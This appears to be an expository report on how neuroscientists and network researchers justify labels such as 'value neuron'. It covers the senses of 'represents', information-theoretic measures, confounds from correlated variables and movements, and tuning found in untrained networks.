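# What It Means to Say That a Neuron or Network Unit Represents a Quantity

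## Units, their activity, and four senses of "represents"

In neuroscience and research on artificial neural networks, a representation is a state inside a system that stands for something else, usually something outside the system. Researchers look for such states in the activity of neurons or artificial units, and they often claim that a single neuron represents value or that a single unit represents trust. They use these claims to help explain what the system does. For example, if a neuron represents the value of an offer, its firing may help explain why the animal took the offer.

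But a single neuron or unit gives only one number at a time, and that number varies with many things. Researchers need an argument to claim that the unit represents a particular one of them, and the argument they need depends on what they mean by "represents". They use the word in at least four senses, and good evidence that a unit represents something in one sense can be no evidence that it does in another.

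### Firing rates, activations and layers

Neurons send signals to each other mainly as brief electrical pulses, or spikes. The spikes of one neuron look much alike, so experimenters usually count them. The firing rate is the count divided by the length of time: 12 spikes in 200 milliseconds make a rate of 60 per second. (Whether the exact timing of spikes matters as well is an old question, so the rate is already a choice of summary.)

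A unit in an artificial network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation. One common function turns every negative sum into zero and leaves other sums unchanged. With inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −3, and a constant of 1, the sum is −1 and the activation is 0. If the second input drops to 0, the sum and the activation are both 2. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well, and nobody specifies what a given unit is for.

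This report uses "unit" for both neurons and the elements of artificial networks. A unit's activity is the number it outputs at a given moment. A layer is a group of units that take their inputs from the same earlier group and pass their activity on to a later one. The layers between a network's input and its output are hidden layers, and their units are hidden units. Brains have a rougher version of this order. Visual signals travel from the retina through a relay to the primary visual cortex (V1) and then to further areas, though many connections also run backwards. A downstream reader of a unit is any later part of the same system that takes the unit's activity as input.

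### How a unit gets its label

A unit's label is the word or phrase that researchers use for what it represents. Researchers in both fields choose labels in much the same way. They pick a variable, vary it, measure the unit's activity, and name the unit after the variable if the activity follows it well. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* that some experimenters start with a variable, such as whether a picture shows a face, and look for the activity that goes with it, while others start with a neuron and look for the variable.

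Suppose the variable is the angle of a striped pattern on a screen. The experimenter shows the pattern at twelve angles, many times each, and plots the neuron's average firing rate against the angle, which gives a tuning curve. If the curve peaks at 45 degrees and falls away on both sides, the experimenter reports the cell as an orientation neuron that prefers 45 degrees. In 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began to describe cells in the visual cortex of cats by their responses, and the tuning curve has been a standard tool since.

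With several candidate variables, researchers fit a regression, an equation that predicts the unit's activity from the variables. They score it by the share of the variance in the activity that the prediction accounts for. A straight-line fit can miss a strong dependence. For example, activity that is high at both ends of a variable's range and low in the middle may have no linear correlation with the variable, even if the variable determines the activity exactly.

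A probe works in the opposite direction, predicting the variable from the activity of one or more units. It is a simple trained model, often a linear one, and neuroscientists call it a decoder. A variable is decodable if a probe can recover it, though the system itself may never do so. A probe's failure doesn't show that the information is absent. Pohl and colleagues note that a decoder's performance sets only a lower bound on the information present, because the decoder may be too simple for the relationship or the researcher may have too little training data.

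None of these methods can identify a variable that the experimenter did not include. Pohl and colleagues give the example of an experimenter who looks for a brain response to the ripeness of apples, using a variety in which red apples tend to be ripe and green ones tend not to be. A response to colour will then look like a response to ripeness. To find the mistake, the experimenter must think of colour and test apples that stay green when ripe.

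### One neuron or a whole pattern

In his 1972 paper *Single units and sensation*, the British neuroscientist Horace Barlow defended naming single neurons for what they represent. He proposed that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons. Each would correspond to a pattern of external events about as complex as those a word stands for, and a high firing rate would correspond to high certainty that the pattern is present. If Barlow was right, it makes sense to ask what one neuron means, and a single word or short phrase is the right kind of answer.

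*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) makes the case for distributed schemes as an alternative to local ones. A local scheme gives each entity its own computing element. In a distributed scheme, each entity corresponds to a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element takes part in the patterns for many entities. In the paper's example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If the gorilla pattern resembles the chimpanzee pattern, changing the connections out of the chimpanzee pattern also changes the effects of the gorilla pattern, so the network also predicts that gorillas like onions. With one unit per animal, what the network learns about chimpanzees doesn't carry over to gorillas unless the designer adds a mechanism for spreading activity to similar animals.

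In the scheme of Hinton and colleagues, an active unit stands for a "microfeature" of the item, though a microfeature may not have an everyday name. They acknowledged that local schemes are appealing because a theorist who builds a network with one unit per concept knows what each unit stands for and can easily name it. But they warned that this feeling of understanding can be an illusion if concepts are actually represented by patterns of activity across many units.

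Single neurons in V1 respond to a pattern's contrast as well as its angle, so one neuron's firing rate is not enough to determine the angle. But Pohl and colleagues describe 2012 work by Berens and colleagues in which a decoder could recover the angle from the population regardless of contrast. The label "represents orientation" may therefore describe the population well but its individual neurons poorly.

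### Four things the word can mean

A neuron in the middle temporal area (MT) of a monkey's brain fires more for motion in one direction than in others. Someone who says that such a neuron represents rightward motion could mean any of the following.

- Information: the neuron's activity depends statistically on the direction of motion, so that knowing the one narrows down the other.
- Usable format: a reader no more powerful than the next stage of the brain could recover the direction from the activity.
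- Use: the rest of the brain relies on the activity as a guide to the direction, and the monkey judges as it does partly because of it.
- Function: the neuron is supposed to track rightward motion, so that strong firing during leftward motion would be an error and not just one more fact about when the neuron fires.

Each sense requires different evidence. Recording from a neuron while dots move on a screen is enough to show that it carries information about the motion. To test whether that information is in a usable format, researchers train a deliberately simple decoder on the activity. Showing use requires an intervention. In 1990, Salzman, Britten and Newsome stimulated MT neurons that shared a preferred direction, and the monkeys' reports of the motion shifted towards that direction. Function can't be established by measuring activity alone, because it also requires some account of what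 the neuron is for.

A unit can represent a quantity in one sense but not in another. The retina's output carries information about which object is in view, since all the visual system's information about the object passes through it, but the brain must process that output through many more steps before a simple decoder could identify the object as a cup. A state can also be informative and easy to decode even if the system never uses it.

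### Three levels of talk about representation

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, aim to map this variety in *Use and usability* without ruling on which sense is right. They say they may not agree on a definition among themselves. They distinguish four aspects: an internal state may carry information; the information may be useful for the system's goals; it may be in a usable format; and the system may actually use it. Usefulness is missing from the list of senses above, and it depends on the task. The texture of a maze's walls is useless to a rat looking for food, but becomes useful if the rat considers climbing out.

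Baker and colleagues build three levels of thinking from the four aspects. At Level 1, a representation only has to carry information. Any nonconstant function of the data counts as a representation of the data, so a hidden layer represents the network's input and a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Computer scientists often talk this way, which lets them compare the mathematical properties of hidden layers without first settling a philosophical question.

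The drawback of Level 1 is that it does not allow a representation to be wrong. Baker and colleagues compare a person who wears prism glasses that flip the visual image with a person who does not. The wearer reaches to the left for things on the right, and it is natural to say that the visual system has got their positions wrong. But flipping the image loses no information. Each position in the world still produces its own distinct pattern of activity, so the statistical dependence between world and brain is equally strong in both people, and a measure of information cannot distinguish them.

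Level 1 also fails to give a unit a single content. Simple cells in V1 respond to a bright patch beside a darker one at a certain angle. Such a cell carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, and small elements of visual texture, so at Level 1 it represents all of these. Baker and colleagues add that Level 1 has trouble with imagined things, because no present stimulus produces them, and that it implies that causes and effects always represent each other.

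Level 2 also requires the information to be useful, in a usable format, or both. A good reason for this requirement is that information about the world can only stay the same or shrink along a chain of processing stages, so by the standard of information alone, the retina would represent objects at least as well as any later stage that depends on it. The later stages change the format of the information so that a simple decoder can extract it. Researchers usually test for this with linear decoders, assuming that a neuron or a network layer can do at least what a linear decoder does. Pohl and colleagues are sceptical of fixing such a limit in advance, since single neurons already compute nonlinear functions of their inputs.

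At Level 2 a response can be an error, but only relative to a task that the researcher assumes. The fusiform face area (FFA) is a patch of human cortex that responds strongly to faces. Suppose it responds the same way to an electrical outlet that looks like a face. At Level 1 it correctly represents "face or face-like outlet". At Level 2, if we assume its task is to find other people, its response to the outlet is an error. Baker and colleagues grant that Level 2 offers no way to settle a disagreement about which task to assume.

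Level 3 requires actual use, meaning a causal effect on later processing or behaviour. Even this does not always settle what the activity represents. Researchers have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small moving dark spots and drives the frog's snap at prey, but they still argue over whether the activity there means "frog food" or "small moving object". Level 3 also excludes some states that one might want to count as representations. For example, a person may have memorised a sentence in a foreign language by sound alone, and the memory guides nothing they do until they learn the language.

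Baker and colleagues insist that the levels are not a ranking, and that seems right for research programmes as a whole. But the level matters for a claim about a particular unit, because people use such claims for purposes such as explaining behaviour. Saying that a monkey chose the juice because a neuron signalled its value is a Level 3 claim, while a tuning curve is Level 1 evidence. A small poll suggests that this gap is common. At a conference in 2024, the team asked visitors to their poster at which level they think about representation and at which level they publish. Some reported thinking at a higher level than they publish at, and nobody reported the reverse.

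### Putting numbers on it

Where Baker and colleagues sort ways of talking, Pohl and colleagues sort kinds of evidence. They name four relations that neuroscientists test when they argue that a response represents a feature: sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. Information theory defines the first three. The entropy H of a variable measures, in bits, how uncertain its value is, and the mutual information I between two variables is the amount by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. With s for the feature of interest, n for other features and r for the neural response:

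Sensitivity = I(s;r) / H(s)

Specificity = I(s;r) / H(r)

Invariance = 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s)

The vertical bar means "given". Each quantity runs from 0 to 1. High sensitivity means that the feature can be inferred from the response. High specificity means that the feature explains most of the variation in the response. High invariance means that other features make no difference to the response once the feature of interest is fixed.

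A made-up unit shows how much sensitivity, specificity and invariance can differ. Half of the apples in a crate are ripe, and half of the ripe apples and half of the unripe ones are large. The unit gives 0 spikes for a small unripe apple, 1 for a large unripe one, 2 for a small ripe one and 3 for a large ripe one. Ripeness has an entropy of 1 bit, the spike count has an entropy of 2 bits, and they share 1 bit. So the unit's sensitivity to ripeness is 1, while its specificity is 0.5. Its invariance to size is 0, because size fully determines the spike count once ripeness is fixed. A regression on ripeness still accounts for 80 percent of the variance in the spike count, and the average count rises from 0.5 for unripe apples to 2.5 for ripe ones. Most experimenters would be happy to call this a ripeness unit, even though half of the information in its spike count is about size.

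Pohl and colleagues also define conditional versions of sensitivity and specificity, which hold the other features fixed. These can show that a unit that seemed to respond to ripeness actually responds to colour, because among apples of one colour its activity no longer distinguishes ripe from unripe. Conditional measures can also detect a dependence that the plain ones miss. For example, a unit might be active only when exactly one of two conditions holds, where each condition holds half the time, independently of the other. The unit's tuning curve for each condition alone would be flat. Pohl and colleagues calculate that its sensitivity to either condition alone is 0, but becomes 1 when the other condition is held fixed.

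Functionality, the remaining relation, means that later processes get their information about the feature from this response. However much information the response carries about the feature, that cannot establish functionality, because two things may share information through a common cause. Pohl and colleagues give the example of a brain area that picks up activity spilling over from its neighbour. The area would carry information about ripeness and about whether the person will eat the apple, but it would have no part in the decision.

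Their review of research on numerosity, the number of items in a collection, applies the framework to a current dispute. Neurons in the parietal cortex of monkeys respond to the number of dots in a cloud even when experimenters hold the density and total area of the dots fixed, and damage or interference in the region impairs the processing of number. These findings show sensitivity and functionality. Invariance is in doubt because, in a 2013 brain-imaging experiment, the number to which a patch of human parietal cortex responded best changed with the size of the items. The region may represent a combination of number and size, or, according to one proposal, its neurons may become specific to number only when the task requires it.

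The two frameworks and the four senses line up only in part.

| Sense of "represents" | Level of thinking | Relation to test |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Level 1 | Sensitivity, specificity |
| Usable format | Level 2, together with usefulness | None of its own; simple decoders and invariance bear on it |
| Use | Level 3 | Functionality |
| Function, with the possibility of error | Levels 2 and 3, given a task | None of its own |

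The gap in the last row is partly deliberate. Pohl and colleagues say they want to systematise how neuroscientists study representation and leave the question of what a representation is to philosophers. Their framework covers only features of the environment, and they say it would need extending to cover motor commands, goals and values. Sprevak and Fallon report in *Intro to the Symposium* that John Krakauer and William Ramsey argue the framework still overstates what neuroscience gains in explanation and prediction by positing neural representations. *Mental Representation Without Neural Representation* goes further and argues that Pohl and colleagues repeat common mistakes about what counts as evidence for neural representations.

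### What working scientists say they mean

Two surveys asked researchers directly. Vilarroya (2017), in *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, wrote to 266 authors who had used the word "representation" in recent papers. About half worked on place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is at a particular spot. The others used trained classifiers to look for patterns in brain scans. He asked for their intuitive definition of representation, whether one can measure it, and if so, how and in what unit (cells, local populations or networks). He received 102 sets of answers.

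There were nearly as many definitions as replies, but all except one had two parts, something neural and something in the environment. The respondents used four families of verbs to link them. Some wrote that the activity points to the feature, others that it carries information about it, that it encodes it, or that it maps or mirrors it. Vilarroya thought most would accept that a representation is a pattern of neural activity that "stands for some environmental feature" in the workings of the brain, a phrase compatible with all four senses.

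The researchers were not strict about measurement and accepted almost any reliable statistical link. Vilarroya drew further conditions from the replies and the literature, including that the feature must mean something to the animal. He imagines a scientist who finds a response that occurs reliably and only with things weighing less than 125 grams. Without that condition, she could claim to have found a neural representation of things under 125 grams.

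Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, gave people short descriptions of invented experiments instead of asking for definitions. In each experiment, a neuron or brain area responds to pictures of faces. Participants rated how far they agreed with six ways of describing the response, from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). Three were about meaning (the activity "represents", "is about" or "identifies" the stimulus), two were causal ("responds to", "processes") and one was "carries information". Of the 736 people who finished, the analysis covered 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers.

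Nearly everyone said yes when asked whether cognition involves representations. Faced with a concrete case, they hesitated. Neuroscientists and psychologists accepted the causal descriptions and "carries information", but on "represents" their average answer was "neither agree nor disagree". The answers clustered around that middle point, so this was no standoff between two camps. Favela and Machery then varied the cases:

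- Whether the response came from one neuron or a whole brain area made almost no difference.
- A response to faces only, as against faces and houses, made psychologists more willing to say "represents". For neuroscientists the effect did not reach significance.
- Showing the area as part of a larger network for recognising faces did not detectably change anyone's willingness to say "represents".
- When a face area responded once to a house, neuroscientists and psychologists declined to say that it had misrepresented the house.

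Favela and Machery interpret the last result as a sign of confusion. Philosophers generally hold that a representation must be able to misrepresent, unlike a natural sign such as smoke, which cannot misrepresent fire. A reader of their *Precis of "Investigating the Concept of Representation"* suggested a milder explanation, that scientists may want to know much more about a brain area before they say that it misrepresents something. Favela and Machery replied that their data could not rule this out.

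In the survey, scientists rated "represents" and "carries information" differently, so they probably don't treat the two as synonyms. They seem to expect something more of a representation. The obvious candidate is a role in a larger network, but evidence of such a role did not change their ratings.

### Is the ambiguity a fault?

Favela and Machery think it probably does harm. They point to brain scans in which motor and perceptual areas become active while people think about the meaning of concepts. Some researchers take this activity to be part of the concept, while critics call it incidental. Favela and Machery say researchers cannot settle this argument without a clearer idea of what makes activity a representation. Scientists could sharpen the concept of representation, drop it, or accept its imprecision, as biologists have with "gene". Favela and Machery doubt that sharpening or dropping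 it would succeed in practice.

Richmond (2023), in a commentary on *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, objects that the paper's test assumes too much about what scientific concepts are for. Engineers model traffic with the mathematics of fluids, and a survey asking them whether traffic is a fluid would miss the point of doing so. "Representation" might likewise lead to useful models and questions without dividing brain activity into what represents and what doesn't. Scientists' inability to classify cases therefore doesn't show that the concept is useless. The objection is less helpful for defending a claim that a given neuron represents value, because that claim does classify a case.

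Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa give a more thorough defence in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*. They argue that scientists use the concept to explain how nervous systems produce capacities such as perception and memory, but these capacities are still loosely defined and nobody knows yet what a successful explanation will look like. It may depend on single neurons, on networks, or on changes over time, so fixing the meaning of "representation" now would mean guessing which explanation will succeed. They do reject uses of the word that serve only professional gain or have nothing to do with the explanatory goal.

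A reader commenting on their essay asked how scientists will recognise success if the goal is unspecified. The reader also held that no number of correlations will ever show what a neuron's activity is about, and that neuroscience could do all its work with correlational and causal descriptions.

A particular claim can be precise even if the general concept is ambiguous, and much of the harm that Favela and Machery describe arises when researchers don't state which sense of "represents" they mean. Stating the sense makes their own example easier to assess. One claim is that motor areas carry information about concepts, which the scans may support. Another is that people rely on those areas to understand the concepts, which researchers can test by disturbing the areas and seeing whether understanding suffers.

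Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa describe a case that is a problem for the proposal to do without representation altogether. Neurons in the retina respond to mechanical pressure as well as to light, which is why people see spots of light when they press on a closed eye. Scientists nevertheless say that these neurons represent light. A purely causal description would list both light and pressure. To single out light, a scientist has to refer to what the neurons contribute to seeing, and a record of when they fire does not contain that.

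## Covariation: why a unit that tracks one thing tracks many

The activity of neurons in the retina covaries with pressure on the eye as well as with light, where covariation means any statistical dependence between a unit's activity and a variable. Most units covary with several variables, because a unit whose activity depends on one variable also depends statistically on the variables that tend to change with it. Researchers usually measure covariation with a correlation or with mutual information. These can give very different results for the same unit, and neither identifies the variable that drives it.

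The correlation, r, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations:

r = cov(x, y) / (σ_x σ_y)

Values of 1 and −1 mean a perfect line, rising or falling, and r² is the share of the variance that a straight-line fit accounts for. Mutual information, the basis of the sensitivity measure of Pohl and colleagues, picks up dependence of any shape. In terms of entropy:

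I(x;y) = H(x) − H(x|y), with H(x) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Mutual information is zero only if the variables are independent.

### An invented unit that follows salience

Suppose the activity of a unit, u, in an animal's brain always equals the salience of what has just happened, meaning how strongly the event grabs the animal's attention. Researchers recording from u don't know this. They suspect that it represents value, which is how good or bad an outcome is for the animal, so they give rewards of 0, 1 and 3 drops of juice. Bigger rewards grab more attention, so u's activity is 0, 1 and 3, and its correlation with value is exactly 1.

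Then they add two penalties, a weak puff of air to the face (value −1) and a strong one (value −3). Each is as salient as the reward of the same size. Later they play a loud tone that no outcome follows.

| Event | Value | Size of outcome | Salience (= u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong puff | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Weak puff | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One drop | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three drops | 3 | 3 | 3 |
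| Loud tone | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If the five outcomes without the tone are equally frequent, the correlation between u and value is 0, because u rises on both sides of zero and the two slopes cancel. But u still carries a lot of information about value, because it gives the size of the outcome, though not its sign. Without u, the five equally likely values leave log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of uncertainty. If u is 0, the value must be 0. If u is 1 or 3, which happens on four trials out of five, the sign is still unknown, which leaves 1 bit. The average uncertainty left is 0.8 bits, so u carries 1.52 of the 2.32 bits.

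In the terms of Pohl and colleagues, u has a sensitivity to value of 1.52/2.32, or 0.66, and a specificity of 1, because value fully determines u across these five outcomes. For size, both are 1. Calling u a size unit would still be wrong, though a careful team would choose that label over "value" based on these scores. Size and salience have matched on every trial so far, and only the tone separates them. The tone has no outcome, so its size is 0, but u's response to it is 2.

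Even then, the evidence for the wrong label looks good, because u still correlates with size at 0.81 across all six equally frequent events. Most experimenters would consider that high for a real neuron. The label "value" is nearly as hard to rule out with a limited test. If the researchers had added only the weak puff to their three rewards, the correlation with value would also have been 0.81.

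### The general argument

A better statistic would not have helped in the experiment that used rewards only. Value, size and salience took the same three values on every trial, so no analysis of those data could separate them. The same reasoning applies far beyond u:

1. Variables in the world are correlated. A larger reward is usually also more surprising and more arousing, and the animal moves sooner to get it.
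2. An experiment varies only a few variables on purpose. The others stay fixed, vary along with those few, or vary without anyone recording them.
3. A regression can rank only the variables that a researcher puts into it. If the driving variable is missing, a correlated one gets the credit, as ripeness would for colour in the example of the apples.
4. So a good fit between a unit's activity and a variable does not exclude rivals outside the regression.

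Adding the rival variable to the regression doesn't help if the experiment never separated it from the favoured one. With rewards only, a regression of u on both value and salience has no unique solution, because full weight on value, full weight on salience, and half on each all fit perfectly.

Experiments can still rule out claims about what a unit tracks. The five-outcome experiment refutes the claim that u rises with value, because u is as high for the strong puff as for three drops. But showing that value fits best among the variables tested does not show that the unit represents value. This inference can also fail for statistical reasons, even when there is no rival variable, and such failures have produced false "value" neurons in brain recordings.

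### Can a better experiment remove the problem?

An experimenter will reply that this just calls for better experiments. If two variables vary together, the experimenter can design a task that separates them, as the tone did for u.

*Amplitude modulations of cortical sensory responses in pulsatile evidence accumulation* (Koay, Thiberge and colleagues, 2020) describes a task that goes far in this direction. Mice ran down a virtual corridor while towers flashed up at random places on the left and right, and were rewarded at the end for turning towards the side with more towers. Out of 10,113 neurons in six regions at the back of the cortex, including V1, the team concentrated on 891 that responded briefly after each tower. The strength of the response differed from one tower to the next, even though these look like plain visual neurons, and the team investigated what varied with it.

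They trained linear decoders to recover six variables from the response strengths: the mouse's view angle, its running speed, the running difference between right and left towers, the turn it would make, and the choice and the reward on the previous trial. The decoders recovered the first four accurately, the previous reward less well, and the previous choice hardly at all.

The six variables are correlated. For example, a mouse that is going to turn right tends to rotate its view to the right beforehand, so a decoder could recover the choice indirectly, through the view angle. Koay and colleagues therefore replaced the variables with the closest set of six uncorrelated ones, each of which still correlated with its original at more than 0.85. The decoders' scores dropped a little, but view angle, speed, tower difference, choice and previous reward remained decodable. In a separate experiment,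 the team locked the view angle for most of the run. The tower difference and the choice were still decodable, so changes in perspective can't be the only source of that information.

Better design excluded a particular rival, as its defenders promise, but the neurons still tracked five variables, in responses that at first looked purely visual. Koay and colleagues also mention an earlier, similar task in which choice was closely correlated with view angle. In that task, view angle and position in the maze accounted for most of the activity in parietal cortex, and choice added little. Their own task separated choice from view angle, and they found information about choice in every region they examined. The label a neuron gets can depend on which variables the task separates.

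The procedure removes only linear dependence between the six listed variables, and u shows how much dependence can remain. The decoders also read groups of neurons rather than single cells. For single cells, the team compared four models of what changes the response strength. The simplest used only the angle of the tower and the running speed, and one of the other three was best for more than 85 percent of the cells. For about two thirds of the cells, the best model included choice or tower counts. This is good evidence against the simplest model, but it shows only which of the four models was best for each cell.

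No experiment can test every combination of variables. Ten variables with two settings each have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have more than a million, while a trained mouse may do several hundred trials in a session. Experimenters can test fewer combinations if they assume that the variables don't interact, but that assumption is often in doubt. They also can't set some variables, most importantly the animal's own movements.

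### Movements across the whole brain

A mouse in an experiment whisks, sniffs, licks and shifts its legs whether or not the task calls for it. Until fairly recently, most researchers recorded little of this movement. Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *Spontaneous behaviors drive multidimensional, brainwide activity*, filmed the faces of mice while recording about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex. The mice had no task, and in six of the nine recordings they sat in darkness. Sixteen measures of facial movement predicted 21 percent of the variance in the neurons' activity, or 31 percent of the reliable variance, the part that doesn't look like independent noise in each cell. Running speed, pupil size and whisking, the measures researchers had mostly used before, predicted about half as much.

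Recordings from three more mice, with eight probes in each, gave a similar result for areas from the frontal cortex to the midbrain. Facial movement predicted an average of 21.9 percent of the total variance across these areas, and 35.7 percent in the thalamus.

When Stringer and colleagues showed pictures to the mice, they found that the same neurons responded to both the pictures and the mice's movements. Neurons with similar responses to pictures were no more alike in their responses to movement. The two signals were easier to separate across the population, because the activity patterns for pictures and those for movement overlapped along only one dimension. A later stage that receives input from many neurons could therefore separate the signals, but an experimenter who looks at one neuron's firing rate can't use these patterns to do so.

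Musall, Kaufman and colleagues (2019), in *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements*, measured the same thing in mice performing a task. The mice heard clicks or saw flashes on one side and, after a delay, licked a spout on that side for water. Two cameras and other sensors recorded how the rest of their bodies moved. The team fitted a linear model to the activity of more than 13,000 single neurons, using three groups of variables: the task (such as the stimulus and the choice), the movements the task required (such as grabbing a handle and licking), and all other movements.

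There are two ways to score a group in such a model. The first is to predict from that group alone, which gives an upper bound on what the group contributes in a linear model, because the score includes whatever the group shares with the others. The second is to scramble the group inside the full model and measure how much the prediction worsens, which gives a lower bound.

| Group of variables | Variance predicted alone | Variance lost when scrambled |
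|---|---|---|
| Task | 12.3% | 1.8% |
| Required movements | 10.7% | 1.2% |
| Other movements | 32.6% | 21.2% |

The full model predicted 37 percent of the variance. The task row matters most for labeling what the activity represents. Someone who records only the task variables, as many experimenters have done, would credit the task with 12.3 percent of the variance, but all but 1.8 points of that could be predicted equally well from the mouse's movements.

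Averaging over many trials should cancel out random fidgeting, but it did not remove the effects of many of the movements Musall and colleagues recorded, because those movements occurred at regular moments in the trial. In images of activity across the whole cortex, movements that the task did not require captured about 83 percent of the information that the task variables did. Two cells had average responses of similar shape, but the model attributed one response mainly to the task and the other mainly to unrequired movement. In four mice followed through ten weeks of training, these movements became more tightly aligned with the task as the mice improved. Experimenters generally prefer well-trained animals, which may be the ones in which movement and task are hardest to separate.

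The argument about rival variables also applies to movement, so a regression that predicts neurons' activity from movement does not show that they represent movement. A mouse that has made a decision may lean towards the spout, and the lean then predicts activity that belongs to the decision. Musall and colleagues note that movement-related activity may reflect a change in internal state, such as arousal, though they think the patterns they found are too specific for that to be the main explanation.

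Sometimes the original interpretation of a neuron's activity holds up when other variables are considered. *Anterior cingulate cortex mixes retrospective cognitive signals and ongoing movement signatures* reports on neurons in a frontal area of the mouse brain that seem to carry the history of recent trials. The team added posture, head angle and video of the body to the regression, and these alone could not explain the history signals. A claim that has passed such a test is much stronger than one that has not been tested this way. *The spatial and temporal structure of neural activity across the fly brain* reports a similar link to movement in flies, where the activity of most recorded neurons rose or fell with running and flailing.

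### How much depends on the test

The largest survey so far comes from the International Brain Laboratory. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) pooled recordings from 139 mice in 12 laboratories, covering 279 brain areas. The probes picked up 621,733 units, of which 75,708 passed strict tests for being single neurons. Every mouse did the same task. A pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to centre it.

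The mice were right on about 81 percent of trials, so the side of the pattern and the direction of the turn usually went together. Meshulam and colleagues used several analyses that handle this correlation differently. In one, they decoded each variable separately and ignored its correlations with the others. They could decode the side of the pattern from many areas in the cortex, thalamus, midbrain and hindbrain within a tenth of a second after it appeared, but they warn that activity in some of these areas may reflect the choice instead.

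Their test for single neurons compared only trials that differed in one variable, such as trials with the pattern on the left and trials with it on the right, with the choice and other task variables held constant. Only 0.5 percent of neurons responded to the side of the pattern, and even in the visual cortex the figure was no more than about 10 percent. This may be partly because many visual neurons respond to places on the screen where the pattern never appeared. The test is also weaker than decoding because it examines noisy neurons one at a time. The low percentages therefore don't prove that the decoders were picking up choice, but a reader who sees that an area "represents the stimulus" needs to know which test the claim is based on. Activity related to the coming movement was found almost everywhere in the brain.

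The single-neuron test controls for the variables that the experimenters defined, such as stimulus, choice and reward. It does not control for whisking or posture, although the results of Stringer, Musall and their colleagues make both obvious candidates for control.

### The stimuli that nobody showed

Rivals can also be missing because the experimenter never presented them. The best-known case is the "Jennifer Aniston" neuron. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, Itzhak Fried and colleagues reported showing pictures of celebrities to people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Some cells in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, responded to one person and hardly to anyone else in the set. One cell responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Another responded to pictures of Halle Berry and to her written name, so it can't have been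 tracking a feature of her face.

These neurons come about as close as any found so far to having a one-word meaning. The label still depends on which pictures were shown, because a patient doesn't have time to view pictures of all the many thousands of people, places and things a person can recognise.

In 2006, Stephen Waydo and colleagues, including Quian Quiroga and Fried, used the recordings to estimate how selective such cells are. They took into account how many pictures the patients saw and how many cells responded to none of them. Their best estimate was that a cell responds to roughly half a percent of the things a person can recognise. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 things, each cell would respond to about 50 to 150 of them.

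A short calculation shows why such a cell would look exclusive. Suppose it responds to 0.54 percent of all things, and the researchers show 100 unrelated ones. The chance that it responds to none is 58 percent, and they would probably pass over it. The chance that it responds to exactly one is 32 percent, and to two or more 10 percent. So among the cells that respond to anything, about three out of four respond to a single item, even though each has dozens of others that nobody tried. (The calculation treats the items as independent. If a cell's preferred items are related, as two actresses from the same series are, the outcome depends on which pictures the researchers pick.)

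The discoverers took their results as evidence that each thing activates a small fraction of cells. They did not claim that the cell responds only to Jennifer Aniston, or that no other cell responds to her. The cell responded to Jennifer Aniston and to none of the other pictures the patient saw, so calling it "the Jennifer Aniston neuron" adds a claim about all the pictures the patient never saw.

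### Tuning in networks that have learned nothing

A researcher can present as many stimuli as they like to an artificial network. They can also examine the same network before any training, when its weights are still random, which is impossible with an animal. If a unit already tracks a variable at that point, training can't have made it do so.

Two papers from 2021, by overlapping teams, tested untrained networks for abilities that people often regard as special. In *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks*, Kim, Jang and colleagues showed an untrained image network patterns of dots, with controls for features such as total area and density. Some units responded most strongly to a particular number of dots, with tuning curves much like those of neurons in the parietal cortex of monkeys. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues found units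 that responded more strongly to faces than to other objects.

Kim and colleagues traced the number units to units in earlier layers, some of which become more active as dots are added while others become less active. A random weighted sum of these rising and falling responses will sometimes peak at an intermediate number. With tens of thousands of units, this happens often enough to produce units with preferred numbers across the tested range.

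The significance of these units is disputed. The 2021 papers propose that they explain how newborn animals could have a sense of number or respond to faces before any experience. On that view, the units really do represent number or faces. A sceptic will say that if random weights produce number units, finding some in a trained network or a brain is weak evidence that the system has acquired anything to do with number. Both can be right if they mean different things by "represents". An untrained unit can carry information about number, but the untrained network has no task for which it could use that information, so the tuning curve alone can't be evidence of use or function. The same question arises for more elaborate descriptions of networks, since researchers have also found interpretable learned features in networks with random weights.

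Mok and Love (2019), in *A non-spatial account of place and grid cells based on clustering models*, raised a related doubt about neurons with spatial labels. Besides place cells, the hippocampal region contains grid cells, each of which fires at many spots that form a regular lattice across the floor. Mok and Love used a general learning algorithm that groups similar inputs into clusters. Psychologists use it to model how people learn concepts, and it has no machinery for navigation. When given locations as inputs, it produced responses like those of place and grid cells. In their account, the regular pattern arises because an animal in an open space can be anywhere, so the inputs are spread fairly evenly.

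Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, took networks built to recognise objects in photographs and fed them views from many positions and directions in a virtual room. Many units looked like place cells, and others looked like cells that respond to walls or to the direction of the head. Networks with random weights contained such units too. This is probably because views from neighbouring spots resemble each other. A unit that responds to any visual feature will be more active in the part of the room from which that feature is visible, so a map of its activity against position will show a patch of high activity.

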